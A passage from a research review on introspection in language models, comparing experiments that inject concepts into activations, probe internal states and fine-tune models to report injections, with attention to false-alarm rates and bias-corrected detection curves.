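Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran a version of Lindsey's experiment on two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Injections at the best layer produced claims of detection in 53.9% of trials for Qwen and 31.7% for Llama. Trials without an injection produced no such claims, but there were only 30 of these trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rates could be as high as 12% and 7%.

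The hit rates leave out incoherent replies, which strong injections often cause. Lederman and Mahowald included injection strengths at which as few as 5% of replies were coherent. If half the replies in some condition were incoherent, a detection rate of 54% would mean the model reported 27% of all injections in that condition.

Their control questions are much closer to the detection question than a question about breathing underwater is. During an injection, they asked Qwen whether another model had received an injected thought, whether it felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" about another model as often as about itself. With a strong injection at layer 30, one of its better layers for detection, it answered "yes" to the hands question 29% of the time and to the cow question in 16.3% of coherent replies.

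Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that Qwen detects injections at these layers, because it answered "yes" more often to the detection question than to any control. But subtracting the false-alarm rate in sham trials would overstate its selectivity. Subtracting the "yes" rate for the question about hands instead would leave roughly half of the 53.9%, though that figure averages over several strengths.

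The internal logits are evidence that the model is somewhat sensitive to injections. In trials where it eventually said "no", the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, a shift of 2.3 to 6.9 in the logit gap. The late layers then mostly suppressed this shift. On ordinary questions with the answer "no", injections lowered the ratio, whereas a general push towards "yes" would have raised it.

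Detecting an injection and naming it seem to be separate abilities. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the model notices something unusual and then guesses what it is, and that its correct guesses are partly due to the injection making the right word more likely. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had shown that they could often identify which of nine concepts they had injected from their model's internal logits. They accept the objection that this shows only that the concept's effects persist, not that the model recognises them.

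Singh and colleagues object that models that seem to detect injections can't reliably tell them apart from comparable changes to their input, which suggests that the models are responding to anomalies in general. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that they don't claim the model monitors its own thinking, and they leave open whether it could make that distinction. The two groups also disagree about Qwen2.5-72B. Singh and colleagues found no detection, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found weak detection with the plain question and strong detection when any document was added, so the prompt may explain the difference.

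### Ratings that collapse to one number

In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) show how much information a discrete answer can lose. They asked Llama 3.2 3B to rate its wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9 after every turn of 40 ten-turn conversations. When the model answered with its most likely digit, it used an average of only 1.1 to 3.9 different values per question, and sometimes gave the same number in every conversation.

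The researchers computed the average of all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most probable digit. A model that gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 8 a probability of 0.1 would answer 7, and its weighted average is 7.1. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the model would still answer 7, but the average is 7.45.

They compared these ratings with probes that measure directions in the activations, such as the difference between replies written in a happy mood and a sad one. The probes used activations from the model's reply, before the rating question appeared. The rank correlation between probe and rating was 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for wellbeing, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. With random directions in place of the probes, the correlation stayed between −0.11 and 0.17.

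Ratings and probe scores could correlate only because both drift during a conversation. Martorell and Bianchi therefore checked each turn separately and found clear correlations at the first turn for every rating except focus. They also report that shifting the model's activations along a probe's direction moved the matching rating the expected way, so the link is at least partly causal.

It is less clear that the model reads its internal state directly, because it could instead infer its rating from its earlier replies. Someone else reading a cheerful conversation might also give the model a high wellbeing rating. Random directions can't rule out this explanation, but Ferrara's text-only observer could. The probe is also a weaker answer key than an injection, because nobody knows independently how "interested" the model was.

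### Information inside the model and training to report it

Ferrara trained a linear classifier to tell interventions from shams using the activations. At the layer of the intervention, it was right in 95.8% of 48 held-out cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% for Mistral. With equal numbers of interventions and shams, these accuracies correspond to selectivities of about 0.92 and 0.50. At the later layers Ferrara tested, including the last layer before Mistral's answer, the classifier made no errors. None of 200 classifiers trained on shuffled labels was as accurate as the real one at any layer.

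The activations therefore contained information that was missing from the models' answers. The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from 144 labelled examples, while the models had none. The result also shows only that the information was available, not that the models used it.

Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 400 labelled interventions and 400 labelled shams, then tested it on 100 new interventions and 100 shams. The model got all 200 right, and Ferrara puts the upper limit on its true error rate at about 3%. The test used a kind of intervention that the model had trained on, so it shows that a model can learn to report such changes. It also shows that the experiment would have detected reports from the untrained models if they had made any.

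In their later work, Hahami and colleagues trained small Llama models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection. Averaged over layers and strengths, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance (10%), to 60.6%. Training on random noise instead of concepts raised it only to 14.9%. Larger models gained less, and the 8B model went from 16.8% to 28.3%.

They also report that the training carried over to judging which of two injections was stronger. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is about chance (50%). Each pair of injections appeared in both orders, so a preference for one position would also give 50%. The score of 30.2% therefore suggests that the untrained model tended to choose the weaker injection, in which case reversing its answers would have scored about 70%. The trained model did reach 100% at its best combination of layer and strength,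 so it may have the ability in a narrow range.

### Results that a bias-corrected curve could sharpen

Most of these experiments already recorded a graded measure of the answer. The next table lists what each would need for an informative curve after correcting for answer bias.

| Study | Graded measure | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrara | Stated confidence | Logit gaps, and confidence on unrelated questions during an intervention |
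| Hahami and colleagues | Logit gap for each sentence | Control questions with the answer "yes", and a curve for the controls |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Probability of "yes" for each injected vector | Many different conversations without an injection |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Ratio of "yes" to "no" at each layer | Final logit gaps for all trials, and varied prompts without an injection |
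| Martorell and Bianchi | Probability-weighted rating | Conversations steered up and down, treated as two kinds of case |

Repeating an identical sham (a trial without an injection) adds no information, so the shams have to vary. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a fixed conversation for each prompt, so each prompt has only one distinct sham, however many vectors they injected. Lederman and Mahowald's 30 and 50 shams seem to be repeated samples from one prompt. They show that "yes" is rare for that prompt, but not how much the gap varies between prompts.

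An average probability of 39.9% also doesn't determine the shape of the curve. If every injection produced a probability near 40%, the model's top answer would always be "no" and S would be 0 without a correction, but a cutoff between 0.8% and 40% would raise S to 1. If instead the model gave a near-certain "yes" for four in ten injected concepts and missed the rest completely, S would be about 0.4, and lowering the cutoff would not help.

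A corrected curve could also clarify an experiment by Macar and colleagues. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that Macar's team removed directions associated with refusal from Gemma 3 27B's activations, which raised detection of injections from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Selectivity therefore rose from about 0.11 to 0.57, which looks like a large improvement in self-knowledge.

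But the second pair of rates corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8. At the same d′, a model with a stronger bias towards "no" and a hit rate of 10.8% would have a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Removing the refusal directions may therefore have reduced a bias without making the model any better at telling injections from shams. If so, the bias-corrected curves from before and after the removal should be nearly the same.
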